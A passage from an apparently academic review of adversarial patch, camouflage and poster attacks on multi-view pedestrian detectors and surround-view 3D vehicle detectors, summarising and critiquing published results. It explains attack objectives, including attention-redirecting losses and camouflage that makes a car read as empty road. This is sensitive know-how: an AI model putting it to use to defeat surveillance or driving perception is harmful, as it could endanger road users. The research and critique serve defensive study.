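To attack MVDeTr, Tarchoun and colleagues placed one patch in each view instead of one on each person. They also changed the objective so that the patch scatters the network's attention as well as raising the detection loss. If a patch scatters the sampling points that would otherwise follow the woman's smear on the ground, the network samples empty paving or other people instead, and the score it computes for her position has little to do with her.

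The attack lowered MVDeTr's MODA by 62.57% relative to its clean value. If the clean score was the published 91.5%, that would leave a MODA of about 34%.

The attack on MVDeTr hides some people and also puts detections where nobody is standing, while the patch on MVDet mostly hides people. *MVDGC* (2026), which introduces a newer pedestrian detector, lists a clean recall of 94.0% for MVDeTr alongside the MODA of 91.5%. MODA is recall minus false detections per person present, so the difference of 2.5 points means 2.5 false detections for every hundred people. Under the attack, MODA fell further than recall did, so the number of detections that match nobody must have risen. Some of these may be invented people and others real people reported more than half a metre away, but the two kinds cannot be distinguished from MODA and recall alone.

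The success rates of the two attacks, 73% and 62%, are not a fair basis for ranking them because the attacks target different detectors. They also differ in the number of patches: the attack on MVDeTr uses seven per frame, while the attack on MVDet can use ten times as many.

### One patch to redirect attention, another to cause the error

An attacker can do more by collecting attention in one place than by scattering it. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, examines this approach in detail. It is the conference version of the 2023 preprint on MVDeTr's pointers, and it reports a MODA of 0% after altering less than 1% of the input area.

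The idea of capturing attention comes from conventional transformers, in which attention compares every position with every other. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto et al., 2022) showed that a patch can misdirect the attention of all positions to a single point that the attacker controls. This does not work on MVDeTr because each position samples only a few predicted points, and a patch cannot influence a position that never samples it, whatever the patch's features are.

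Alam and colleagues therefore attack the prediction of the sampling points. They use two kinds of patch, a source and a target. The source patch changes the features from which the network predicts where to sample, so that the sampling points move to the target patch. The target patch contains the pattern that raises the detection loss. Leaving out the sums over heads and layers, the source patch minimises

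$$L_{\text{source}} = \operatorname{mean}\big(\lVert p + d - t \rVert^2\big) - \operatorname{mean}(a)$$

Here $p$ is a ground position that the network is updating, $d$ is the offset to one of its sampling points, $t$ is the location of a target patch, and $a$ is the raw score that determines the sampling point's weight. The first term is small when the sampling points land on the target patch, and the second rewards a high weight on the features sampled there. MVDeTr samples on the ground plane, so the attacker has to convert the patches' pixel positions into ground positions using the calibration matrices of all seven cameras.

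If the attack on the woman in the courtyard works, the network looks up her position, samples the target patch instead of her legs and coat, and gives those samples most of the weight. The target patch can be in another camera's view and far from her on the ground. This could not happen in MVDet, because the homographies are fixed and a camera's features reach only the cells they project onto, plus a small neighbourhood.

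Alam and colleagues compared this pair of patches with a standalone patch, which uses the same pixels to attract the sampling points and raise the detection loss. They computed the patches on 360 Wildtrack frames and tested them on 40. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* gives MODA for patches in three of the seven cameras. Patch width doubles from one column to the next. At the middle size, the two 32 by 32 pixel patches together cover about the same area as the 46 by 46 pixel standalone patch.

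| Patches in three cameras | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern designed for conventional transformers | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Standalone patch | 0.839 | 0.780 | 0.657 |
| Pair, with the source patch changing in size | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.341 |
| Pair, with the target patch changing in size | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.266 |

The baseline in the top row, which draws mainly on the method of Lovisotto and colleagues, is a useful control. Its patches leave MODA at about 0.88 at every size, so covering a little of the image does no visible harm. At the middle size, the standalone patch lowers MODA by about 10 points and the pair lowers it by about 50, although both alter the same number of pixels.

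The gap may arise because the two jobs compete. The changes that redirect attention differ from those that raise the detection loss, and a standalone patch has to make both in the same pixels. Alam and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the gradients by projection, much as some camouflage methods do for conflicting views, but they say this only speeds up the optimisation. Using a separate patch for each job avoids the conflict. Enlarging the target patch helped more than enlarging the source patch, which suggests that redirecting the sampling points takes relatively few pixels.

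### How many cameras the attacker needs

In another test, Alam and colleagues varied the number of attacked cameras but kept the total number of altered pixels constant. The standalone patch was 120 by 120 pixels when they attacked one camera, and each patch was 46 by 46 pixels when they attacked all seven.

| Cameras attacked | MODA, standalone patches | MODA, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.637 |
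| 2 | 0.686 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.058 | 0.000 |

The result for three cameras is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the other four, because MVDeTr's MODA falls to 0.241 even though most people are still in view of a clean camera or two. If 3.74 cameras cover a typical spot and the attacker has three of the seven, on average about 1.6 of the covering cameras are under attack and 2.1 are clean. With separate detectors and a rule that accepts a person found by any camera, those clean views would continue to work as before.

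Much of this follows from the competition between cameras for a fixed total of attention weight. The network computes each weight from the exponential of its raw score. Suppose all seven cameras start with equal scores and an attack adds $a$ to the scores of the points in $m$ cameras. The attacked cameras then hold a share of

$$\frac{m\,e^{a}}{m\,e^{a} + (7 - m)}$$

of the total weight. For one camera, the share is 14% at first, 31% if the attack adds 1 and 77% if it adds 3. For three cameras, the corresponding shares are 43%, 67% and 94%. The clean cameras lose influence without any change to their images, even if a real attack does not raise every score equally.

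The disruption can also spread between cameras. Alam and colleagues point out that each position in one view has pointers to all the views. A position in a clean camera's map can therefore sample altered features from an attacked camera and mix them into its own. In a network with several attention layers, the next layer predicts new sampling points from that mixture, so the source patch can also redirect pointers in views that contain no patch.

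Alam and colleagues tested source and target patches in different camera views. With target patches in four views, MODA was 0.501 when one of the other three views had a source patch and 0.375 when all three did. The attack therefore does not need both kinds of patch in the same image, although every view contained a patch in the second arrangement.

In the charts, every arrangement with a MODA of 0.000 has patches in all seven views. The one with the fewest patches has target patches in all seven and source patches in four. The headline result therefore does not show that an attacker with a few cameras can reduce MODA to zero.

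Alam and colleagues also understate the area of the patches, which they give as 0.1% of the total view area. Two patches of 32 by 32 pixels contain 2,048 pixels, and an image of 1280 by 720 contains 921,600, so a pair in each view covers 0.22%. The figure of 0.1% fits one patch per view. Even the arrangement with the fewest patches, eleven over seven images, covers 0.17%. The abstract's claim of less than 1% is correct, and the patched area is still very small.

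A MODA of exactly zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the detector reports nobody or that it makes equal numbers of correct and false detections. Those numbers are unlikely to have been exactly equal in six different arrangements of patches. Alam and colleagues show some output with no boxes and some with misaligned boxes in random places, so their program may record negative scores as zero. They report MODA but not recall, so it is unclear how many people the patches hid and how many false detections they created.

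The sudden drop for standalone patches, from 0.615 with three cameras to 0.148 with four, should also be treated with some caution. MVDeTr does not combine its views by majority vote, so reaching a majority of the seven cameras does not explain the drop. The fourth camera may have had an unusually good view of the courtyard, or one round of optimisation may have gone much better than another. The chart gives one value for each number of cameras and no range, which is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

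### Twenty seconds in one courtyard

All the results for ground-plane maps come from 40 test frames of Wildtrack, which is about twenty seconds of video if the frames are consecutive. People appear about 800 times in these frames, but many of those appearances are the same person half a second later. The patches also come from frames of the same recording, so the seven cameras and the background are the same. A patch that exploits something particular to that courtyard would do as well in this test as one that exploits a general weakness of the detector.

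Both attacks are white-box, and the one by Alam and colleagues also uses the people's true positions and the cameras' calibration. They mention that an attacker without access to the weights might compute the patches on a substitute model, but they did not test this. The failed transfer from MVDet to MVDeTr suggests that it might not be easy.

Nobody printed these patches, but Alam and colleagues suggest that one person could wear a standalone patch on a T-shirt, and that a pair could consist of a T-shirt and a stationary object such as a bag or tent. In their equations, though, a patch is a square fixed at a chosen pixel position, so it does not move with a wearer and it covers people who should be in front of it. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 32-pixel patch corresponds to a panel 48 centimetres wide at 15 metres, and the 120-pixel patch to one 1.8 metres wide. Each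 of the seven cameras would have to see its own panels face on. A panel that faces one camera is oblique to most of the others, and in a shared courtyard it may also appear in views where the attacker did not want it.

In a separate test, Alam and colleagues averaged the gradients from several positions to make one pattern for all of them. It worked about as well as patterns made for each position, which makes a single printed design more plausible. But they ran the test on Deformable DETR, a detector for single images, so it did not involve seven viewpoints.

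*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, sets out a five-stage scale for judging such attacks. The third stage includes changes in distance, camera and the processor that turns raw sensor readings into a picture. The review also lists success over many frames and effects on tracking as things to measure. The attacks on MVDet and MVDeTr have not met these conditions with a real patch. MODA scores each frame separately, so it would not show whether a person stays hidden long enough to matter.

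The detectors being attacked are also getting old. MVDet dates from 2020 and MVDeTr from 2021, and *MVDGC* compares its own detector with more than half a dozen later ones. *MVDGC* reports results on Wildtrack and on MultiviewX, a synthetic dataset on which MVDeTr's clean MODA is 93.7%. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a ground-plane detector using MultiviewX. Most newer work on attacking attention does not address multi-view detection. Yahn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve transformer detectors, but on single images from the COCO dataset.

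Designers of newer detectors also test them with camera positions not used in training. *MV2GF* (2026) describes one such test, in which a detector is trained on MultiviewX and then used to find people in Wildtrack. Attacks could be tested the same way. If a patch computed on MultiviewX still worked in the Wildtrack courtyard, its effect could not depend on one background or one set of calibration matrices.

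## Attacks on surround-view 3D detection in vehicles

In the Wildtrack courtyard, an attacker has to outweigh clean views of the same person. Cameras on a vehicle face outward, so there is usually no second view of an object. Most neighbouring nuScenes cameras overlap by 15 degrees, which is only 2.6 metres across at a distance of 10 metres. A 4.5-metre car seen side-on cannot fit inside that overlap. Each camera then records part of the car, and a pattern on its door may be complete in one image and cut off in the other.

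The detector also has to estimate distance from appearance, so one altered image can make it miss a car or place the car too near or too far.

### From paint to a wrong box

BEVDet produces 3D boxes with the Lift-Splat method. Suppose a car 20 metres ahead has an adversarial pattern on its boot. The network computes the feature vector $\mathbf{c}$ and the depth probabilities from the same pixels, so the pattern can corrupt either. The table uses invented values to show the main possibilities.

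| Effect of the pattern | Evidence in the cell at 20 m | Evidence in the cell at 26 m | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.8\,\mathbf{c}$ | $0.02\,\mathbf{c}$ | Car at 20 m |
| Depth estimate shifts | $0.1\,\mathbf{c}$ | $0.7\,\mathbf{c}$ | Car at 26 m |
| Depth estimate spreads over 40 distances | $0.025\,\mathbf{c}$ | $0.025\,\mathbf{c}$ | No car |
| Feature changes to $\mathbf{c}'$ | $0.8\,\mathbf{c}'$ | $0.02\,\mathbf{c}'$ | No car, or another object at 20 m |

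A second network then combines each cell's features with those of its neighbours. The output layers score each class in every cell and predict the exact position, size, heading and speed of any box there. If the depth estimate shifts by 6 metres, nuScenes counts a missed car and a false detection, because its loosest matching distance is 4 metres.

BEVFormer has no depth estimate to corrupt, but several of its cells can lie along the same line of sight from a camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a spot 1 metre up on a car 10 metres away is in line with a point half a metre above the road at 20 metres. A cell at 20 metres with a reference point at that height samples the car's painted boot, which blocks the view of anything behind it. The network has to learn which cell along the line contains the car. A pattern on the boot can mislead the network in all of these cells, so it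 can create false objects behind the car as well as hide the car itself.

### Attacks on class and attacks on position

Two 2023 benchmarks compared these designs under attack. They tested detectors from 2021 and 2022, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later attacks still use several of the same models.

Xie and colleagues attacked classification and localisation separately. They attacked classification by raising the detector's classification loss on each real object, without targeting a particular wrong class. They attacked localisation by increasing the absolute errors in position, heading and speed. They tried each attack with faint changes to every pixel and with patches at the centre of each object.

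Four of their detectors can be compared fairly directly because they all use the ResNet-101 image network and have similar clean scores. FCOS3D and PGD-Det predict 3D boxes in each image separately. BEVDet and BEVDepth build a BEV grid, and BEVDepth also uses lidar during training to improve its depth estimates. The table gives mAP in per cent, averaged over several strengths of each attack. The attacked scores again come from a smaller set of scenes than the clean scores.

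| Detector | Clean | Class, all pixels | Position, all pixels | Class, patch | Position, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| PGD-Det | 33.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| BEVDet | 30.2 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| BEVDepth | 33.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 5.8 | 14.1 |

Attacks on class do more damage to the two BEV detectors than attacks on position, whether they use pixels or patches. When the attack changes every pixel, however, the two single-image detectors lose more to attacks on position, which is an exception to Xie and colleagues' claim that attacks on class do more damage. A lower mAP doesn't always mean greater danger. If the detector reports a car as a barrier in the right place, it loses a true positive, but the planning software still has an obstacle to avoid.

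The other main finding is that BEV detectors resist localisation attacks better than non-BEV detectors. When the attack changed every pixel, BEVDepth's NDS was 53% higher than PGD-Det's (0.169 against 0.111). With patches, which are closer to what an attacker on the road could do, BEVDepth's lead shrank to 8%, and BEVDet scored slightly below PGD-Det.

The attack itself may account for some of the BEV detectors' advantage. BEVDet's output layers first pick the cell with the highest score and then add a small correction to the position. A loss on the final position has a gradient for the correction but not for the choice of cell, so an attack that follows this gradient is inefficient at moving the car's predicted position to another cell. FCOS3D predicts distance directly as a number, so the same loss can change it as much as the network allows. An attack that lowered the score in the right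 cell and raised it in a wrong one would be a fairer test of BEVDet.

BEVDet and BEVDepth were also trained on data that oversampled rare classes, while FCOS3D and PGD-Det were not. For another detector, DETR3D, oversampling alone raised the average NDS under attack by 11%.

Xie and colleagues also credit accurate depth estimates with improving robustness. The smaller versions of BEVDepth and BEVDet differ only in how they estimate depth, but BEVDepth's average NDS under attack was 40% higher. When attacks could change every pixel, its advantage was 66% against attacks on class and 31% against attacks on position. If BEVDepth were more robust simply because its depth estimates are harder to shift, its advantage should be greatest against attacks on position. Better depth may also help to gather a car's features in one place, which would make the car easier to recognise as well as to locate.

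### One patch in two overlapping images

Most patches in that benchmark edit one image at a time, so a car that appears in two cameras can carry two unrelated patterns. The 3D-consistent attack of Zhu and colleagues keeps the pattern consistent across cameras.

Their program places a patch of fixed physical size on an object and finds its four corners from the object's annotated 3D box. It projects the corners into the image from each camera that sees them, then warps the pattern into the region they enclose by giving each pixel the colour of the corresponding point on the patch. Because these steps are differentiable, gradients from all of these images can be used to optimise the same pattern.

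In one test, Zhu and colleagues attacked only objects in the overlap between camera views and computed a new set of patches for each frame. The table gives the results for patches of about 5% of the object's size.

| Detector | Builds a BEV grid | mAP, clean → patch | Share of mAP kept | NDS, clean → patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 21.3 → 12.9 | 61% | 32.5 → 22.2 |
| DETR3D | No | 27.3 → 3.5 | 13% | 39.1 → 15.2 |
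| BEVDet | Yes | 19.4 → 3.3 | 17% | 33.8 → 11.1 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 23.5 → 4.4 | 19% | 37.7 → 11.8 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 29.0 → 4.1 | 14% | 45.0 → 14.8 |

A single consistent pattern is enough to defeat four of the five detectors, even when two cameras see the object. Zhu and colleagues conclude that BEV models do worse than the others under this attack. That is correct by NDS, though BEVFormer is only 0.4 points behind DETR3D. By mAP, BEVFormer and BEVDepth score higher than DETR3D, which loses the largest share of its score.

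Unlike the other detectors, FCOS3D processes each image separately, so it has no step where altered features from one camera can spread into a shared result. But it differs from them in many other ways, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of this one.

The test also somewhat favours the attacker. Each patch faces the camera car, so it avoids the foreshortening that a pattern on a car door would undergo. The method also has no step for objects that stand in front of the patch. The experiment did not test separate patterns for each camera on the same objects, so it does not measure how much effectiveness the attacker loses by making the pattern consistent.

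### Do BEV features protect a detector?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that bird's-eye-view (BEV) features make a detector more vulnerable, whereas Xie and colleagues find that they help against attacks on position. The results differ partly because the attacks did. Zhu and colleagues raised each detector's whole training loss, which covers both class and position, and Xie and colleagues also found no advantage from BEV features when the attack targeted class.

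Studies differ on whether DETR3D is a bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector. It predicts a point in space from each of a fixed number of object queries, projects that point into the images and samples the features there. It never builds a BEV grid. Zhu and colleagues therefore contrast it with BEVFormer, but Xie and colleagues count it as a BEV detector.

Comparing DETR3D directly with BEVFormer gives only weak evidence that the grid is harmful. In the next table, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The one-step attack calculates the gradient once, and the ten-step attack recalculates it at each step. The scores are mAP in per cent.

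| Detector | Builds a BEV grid | Clean | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 29.8 | 16.9 | 9.3 |
| DETR3D | No | 34.7 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| BEVDet | Yes | 29.2 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 33.2 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 37.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

DETR3D leads BEVFormer by 4.1 points after a one-step attack but by only 0.2 after a ten-step attack, which makes both detectors fail almost completely. Zhu and colleagues say the ten-step attack reduces BEVFormer's score from 37.0% to 6.3%, but their appendix lists 6.3% for the one-step attack.

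Image size explains some of the gap between FCOS3D and BEVDet. BEVDet normally uses much smaller images than FCOS3D, and when Zhu and colleagues retrained it on images with twice the width and height, its NDS under the ten-step attack rose from 6.8 to 10.8. FCOS3D scored 19.1, so the larger images closed about a third of the gap.

To explain why BEV features might be a weakness, Zhu and colleagues measured how far the ten-step attack moved the image features of DETR3D and BEVFormer. The normalised squared change was almost the same (4.75 and 4.80), so they reason that any difference in robustness must arise later, when BEVFormer builds its grid. In one visualised example, empty parts of the grid show strong responses, and the model then detects many false objects. The grid covers the whole area around the car, so an attacker has many empty places to corrupt.

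The explanation is plausible and consistent with cells along one line of sight sharing pixels. But changes of equal size need not be equally harmful, because a small change in the direction the next layer uses to recognise cars can matter more than a large change in another direction. The visualisation also includes no matching picture of false objects from DETR3D.

The ranking reverses when each patch has to work on many objects. With one pattern per object class at the 5% size, BEVFormer's NDS was 35.9 and DETR3D's was 29.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's lead to its memory of earlier frames, but in their appendix a version without memory still scores 32.9. Memory therefore accounts for about half the lead, and the grid may contribute to the rest.

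Robustness to natural disturbances is a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Under motion blur, BEVDepth had an mAP of 19.8% and FCOS3D 7.4%, but FCOS3D did better under the adversarial changes. Overall, the evidence does not show that BEV features generally make a detector more or less robust to attack. They may help against attacks on position and against patterns shared by many objects, but they offer no apparent protection when an attacker can tailor the pattern to each frame.

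### An object beside the car

Camouflage requires access to the car that the attacker wants to hide. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead place an adversarial object next to the unmodified car. The object starts as a grey cylinder as tall as a person. Their program adjusts its colours and, slightly, its shape so that one design works beside many vehicles.

For each driving scene, the program takes a vehicle's position from the annotations and places the cylinder 10 centimetres from one of the vehicle's rear corners. It uses the camera matrices to transform every point on the cylinder into each camera's coordinates, so the cylinder has the right size and perspective in every image. A differentiable renderer then produces a picture of the cylinder and a mask of the pixels it covers.

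The cylinder may also be partly hidden behind another object. The program first tests whether the cylinder's box in the image overlaps that of another object. If so, it draws a wedge on the ground from the camera to the cylinder and tests whether the other object enters it. Comparing distances alone would be unreliable, because the near end of a long lorry can be closer to the camera than the cylinder without standing in front of it. When an object does block the view, a segmentation network traces its outline, and the program removes those pixels from the cylinder's mask. If there are several cylinders, the program pastes them in order from far to near. The check covers only annotated objects, so the program does not hide cylinders that are behind walls or trees.

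The loss has three parts. One lowers the detector's confidence near the real vehicle, and another increases the error in the vehicle's predicted box. The third compares the BEV features of the altered scene with those of the original:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{B_{\text{adv}} \cdot B_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert B_{\text{adv}} \rVert\,\lVert B_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. Lowering it is meant to disturb the whole scene and create false objects.

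This feature loss had almost no benefit in Li and colleagues' own test, although they present it as a central part of the method. With grey cylinders, BEVDet had an mAP of 26.3%. Lowering the confidence alone reduced this to 15.1%, adding the position loss to 13.1%, and adding the feature loss as well to 13.0%. Shape also contributed little, since optimising the colours alone reduced mAP to 13.6%.

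The main results use 15 cylinders at once. Grey cylinders control for the effect of blocking the view. BEVDet4D is BEVDet with access to an earlier frame. The first three columns of numbers give mAP in per cent with the occlusion check, and the last two give the success rate with and without the check. The success rate is the fall in the number of vehicles detected at an IoU of 0.5, relative to the scene with grey cylinders.

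| Detector | Clean | Grey | Adversarial | Success with occlusion | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 30.9 | 27.5 | 16.0 | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| BEVDet4D | 31.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 50.1% | 59.0% |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 32.2% | 47.2% |

The adversarial cylinders do far more damage than grey ones in the same places, so the colours clearly matter. Ignoring occlusion would have inflated the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points.

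BEVFormer's AP for cars fell from 17.9% to 8.2% when detections had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true position, a relative loss of 54%. With a limit of 4 metres, it fell from 83.7% to 68.4%, a loss of 18%. Much of the damage therefore consists of boxes that have moved or become less accurate, rather than cars that go undetected. The 0.5 metres is the matching distance in the nuScenes protocol, but Li and colleagues interpret it as the vehicle's distance from the sensor.

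In a separate test without the occlusion check, a single adversarial cylinder at a random visible spot reduced BEVDet's mAP to 24.3%, compared with 30.0% for a grey one. Ten adversarial cylinders reduced it to 3.4%, but ten grey cylinders alone lowered mAP by about 9 points. The attack was weakest on nearby vehicles. At an IoU of 0.3, its success rate against BEVDet was 37% for vehicles within 20 metres and 93% for those between 40 and 60 metres.

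Better depth estimates did not obviously protect detectors from the attack. GeoBEV, a newer detector trained with lidar but run on cameras alone, lost 42% of its mAP relative to the scene with grey cylinders. BEVDet, which is trained without lidar, lost the same share.

Li and colleagues argue that the attack exploits what detectors have learned about which objects occur together, citing colours on some cylinders that resemble pedestrians. A simpler explanation is that the network mixes information from nearby pixels and grid cells, so strong features from the cylinder interfere with those of the car. The effect weakened slowly with distance. A cylinder designed for a gap of half a metre succeeded 45% of the time at 10 centimetres from the car and 40% at 3 metres. Both explanations are consistent with this decline, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

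The physical test provides only example photographs, with no success rate. In these, the printed object makes BEVDet shift a box, detect an extra car or, in one case, change its output in a camera view that does not include the object.

### Camouflage that resembles an empty road

The camouflage method of Lyu and colleagues, BEVCA, also attacks BEV features, but with a more specific aim. A simulator renders each scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without any car there. BEVFormer turns both into BEV features, and the program changes the paint to reduce the difference between them:

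$$L_{\text{adv}} = \operatorname{mean}_{M}\,\lvert B_{\text{adv}} - B_{\text{empty}}\rvert$$

The mean covers only the part of the grid inside a mask $M$ around the car.

Suppose one cell has features $(0.1, 0.2)$ for an empty road and $(0.9, 0.6)$ when a normal car stands there. The average difference is 0.6. If the camouflage changes the features to $(0.2, 0.3)$, the difference is only 0.1, and the later stages receive almost the same input as for an empty road. Any later stage that relies on these features can then fail, whether it draws boxes or marks the cells that vehicles occupy.

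The mask extends 15 metres nearer and farther than the car and 15 degrees to either side. For a car 20 metres away, that is about 314 square metres, or 3% of BEVFormer's grid, while the car covers less than 0.1%. A long mask makes sense because altered features can spread along the line of sight.

To test the mask, Lyu and colleagues computed other camouflage with different losses on the same model, BEVFormer-base. The table gives AP for two versions of BEVFormer and segmentation IoU for Lift-Splat-Shoot, with lower scores meaning stronger attacks.

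| What the loss targets | BEVFormer-base | BEVFormer-small | Lift-Splat-Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint, no attack | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.509 |
| Detection scores | 0.564 | 0.683 | 0.450 |
| Image features | 0.392 | 0.564 | 0.380 |
| Features in the detection head | 0.471 | 0.603 | 0.367 |
| Whole BEV grid | 0.612 | 0.704 | 0.498 |
| BEV grid inside the mask | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.253 |

Without the mask, the feature loss has almost no effect, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to noise from the rest of the grid. Li and colleagues also used the whole grid, which may explain why their feature loss added so little. The weak result for detection scores is more surprising, because lowering confidence accounted for most of the cylinder attack's effect. The experiments differ in many respects, but the score-based camouflage barely affects even the model used to compute it, so it may have been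 poorly optimised. If so, the table exaggerates the advantage of BEV features.

The camouflage also did not work in every position. Lyu and colleagues placed the car in six directions and at four distances, with 40 simulated samples for each combination. The average AP was 0.253, but values ranged from 0.001 to 0.641. The highest, at 15 metres and an azimuth of 180 degrees, is above the 0.618 for normal paint in the main test. This result contradicts Lyu and colleagues' description of the attack as strong in all the configurations they tested. They give no separate clean scores for the 24 combinations, so some of the lowest values may reflect positions where BEVFormer also detects an ordinary car poorly.

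### A false car on the road

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, study creation attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there. They place a flat, car-sized poster on the road to make the detector report a vehicle. Earlier posters of this kind had bright patterns that a person would notice, so they designed their method, AdvRoad, to make the poster look like tarmac.

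The attack trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into posters. A second network learns to distinguish these posters from more than 2,000 aerial pictures of real road, and the generator learns to fool it. At the same time, the attack renders each poster onto the road in nuScenes images and adds a false label for a vehicle there. It keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the generator to lower the detector's loss on that label. It also masks out the real objects, which would otherwise dilute the gradient. A second stage can refine a poster for a given scene by adjusting the random numbers while the generator stays fixed.

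The test has 2,000 attempts per detector, with posters 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. An attempt succeeds if the detector reports an object with a score above 0.1 within a set distance of the poster's centre. The table gives the success rates in per cent for two image networks per detector. For comparison, the experimenters used random patterns and photographs of real cars as posters.

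| Detector and image network | Random, 2 m | Car photograph, 2 m | AdvRoad, 2 m | AdvRoad, 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 23.3 |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 28.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 17.7 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 8.2 |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 8.9 |

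The control, an ordinary picture of a car laid flat on the road, fools one version of BEVDet4D in 45% of attempts, only 4 percentage points less than AdvRoad. That detector evidently accepts something that looks like a car without good evidence of its height. For BEVFormer with ResNet-50, the gap is 38 points, so the adversarial pattern accounts for most of AdvRoad's success against that detector.

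Each poster in these tests appears in only one camera's view, because all the posters are within 5 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. The score threshold of 0.1 is low, and a system with a higher threshold would report fewer false cars. The tested distances span only 3 metres, which a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers in about a third of a second.

Wang and colleagues measure how noticeable the posters are with LPIPS, a score from a neural network that estimates how different two images look to people. For the first detector in the table, AdvRoad scored 0.147 and a car photograph scored 0.207, where lower means less noticeable. This supports the claim that AdvRoad's posters blend in better, but it does not show that a driver would overlook one.

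### How well the attacks transfer between detectors

An attacker usually doesn't know which detector a passing car uses. Xie and colleagues tested this case by optimising one patch on many training images and applying it to new images and other detectors. The table shows the relative fall in mAP compared with a random patch of the same size.

| Patch computed on | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer | BEVDet | BEVDepth |
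|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 70% | 73% | 22% | 47% | 41% |
| BEVFormer | 12% | 9% | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| BEVDet | 2% | 4% | 2% | 9% | 4% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that patches from single-image detectors transfer well and that those from BEVDet and BEVDepth do not. The first conclusion is well supported, as FCOS3D's patch degrades every other detector in the table. But BEVDet's patch lowers BEVDet's own mAP by only 9%. The procedure made weak patches on BEV detectors, so the results don't show how well a strong one would transfer.

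The cylinder attack provides a better test of transfer between detectors because it is strong enough against the models it was designed on. Measured by the fall in mAP from the grey baseline, an object that Li and colleagues designed on BEVDet4D was 91% as effective against BEVDet, a closely related detector, as one designed on BEVDet itself. The figure was 58% from BEVFormer to BEVDet and only 33% from BEVDet to BEVFormer. These tests did not use the occlusion check.

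Lyu and colleagues report that BEVCA achieves an average improvement of 36.2% over the best earlier camouflage on four black-box 3D detectors in simulation. All four are versions of BEVFormer, and the team computed the attack on a fifth version. The table compares BEVCA with CNCA, the team's earlier camouflage for single-image detectors. The last three models in the table mark the cells that vehicles occupy and are scored by IoU instead of AP.

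| Model | Normal paint | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to compute BEVCA) | 0.618 | 0.567 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.626 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.381 |
| BEVFormer-base with segmentation | 0.750 | 0.634 | 0.329 |
| BEVFormer-small with segmentation | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.331 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.306 | 0.253 |
| CVT | 0.609 | 0.401 | 0.307 |
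| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.273 |

The average covers improvements ranging from 6% on BEVFormer-tiny to 54% on BEVFormer-small. The segmentation models are a better test of transfer because their designs differ from BEVFormer's. BEVCA still causes the largest drop on all three, but CNCA, which was not designed for BEV models, causes a drop 69% to 79% as large. Most of the damage to these models therefore does not depend on attacking BEV features.

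The earlier camouflages were also at a disadvantage because Lyu and colleagues used the published textures without optimising them again for six car-mounted cameras or for BEVFormer. The comparison shows that the finished BEVCA camouflage is stronger in this setting, but it does not show how much of its lead comes from the new loss.

The extra training on simulated images could also have given all the models shared weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues tested the original models without this training, and the relative drops were mostly similar. BEVFormer-small lost 61% of its AP without the extra training and 60% with it, while Lift-Splat-Shoot lost 41% of its IoU without it and 50% with it. The extra training therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the transfer, although the original models performed so poorly in simulation that their percentages are less reliable.

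The physical test includes BEVDet, so it measures transfer from one detector family to another. Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size car with each camouflage and recorded 150 samples per version from a six-camera platform. The table gives attack success rates, counting only the cases in which each detector found the car in normal paint.

| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to compute BEVCA) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
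| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet, trained with more examples of rare classes | 35.0% | 42.1% |

BEVCA averages 51.18% over the three black-box detectors, and CNCA averages 35.8%. Ordinary variation between recordings may account for some of each figure, so the difference of about 15 points is more informative than the 51%.

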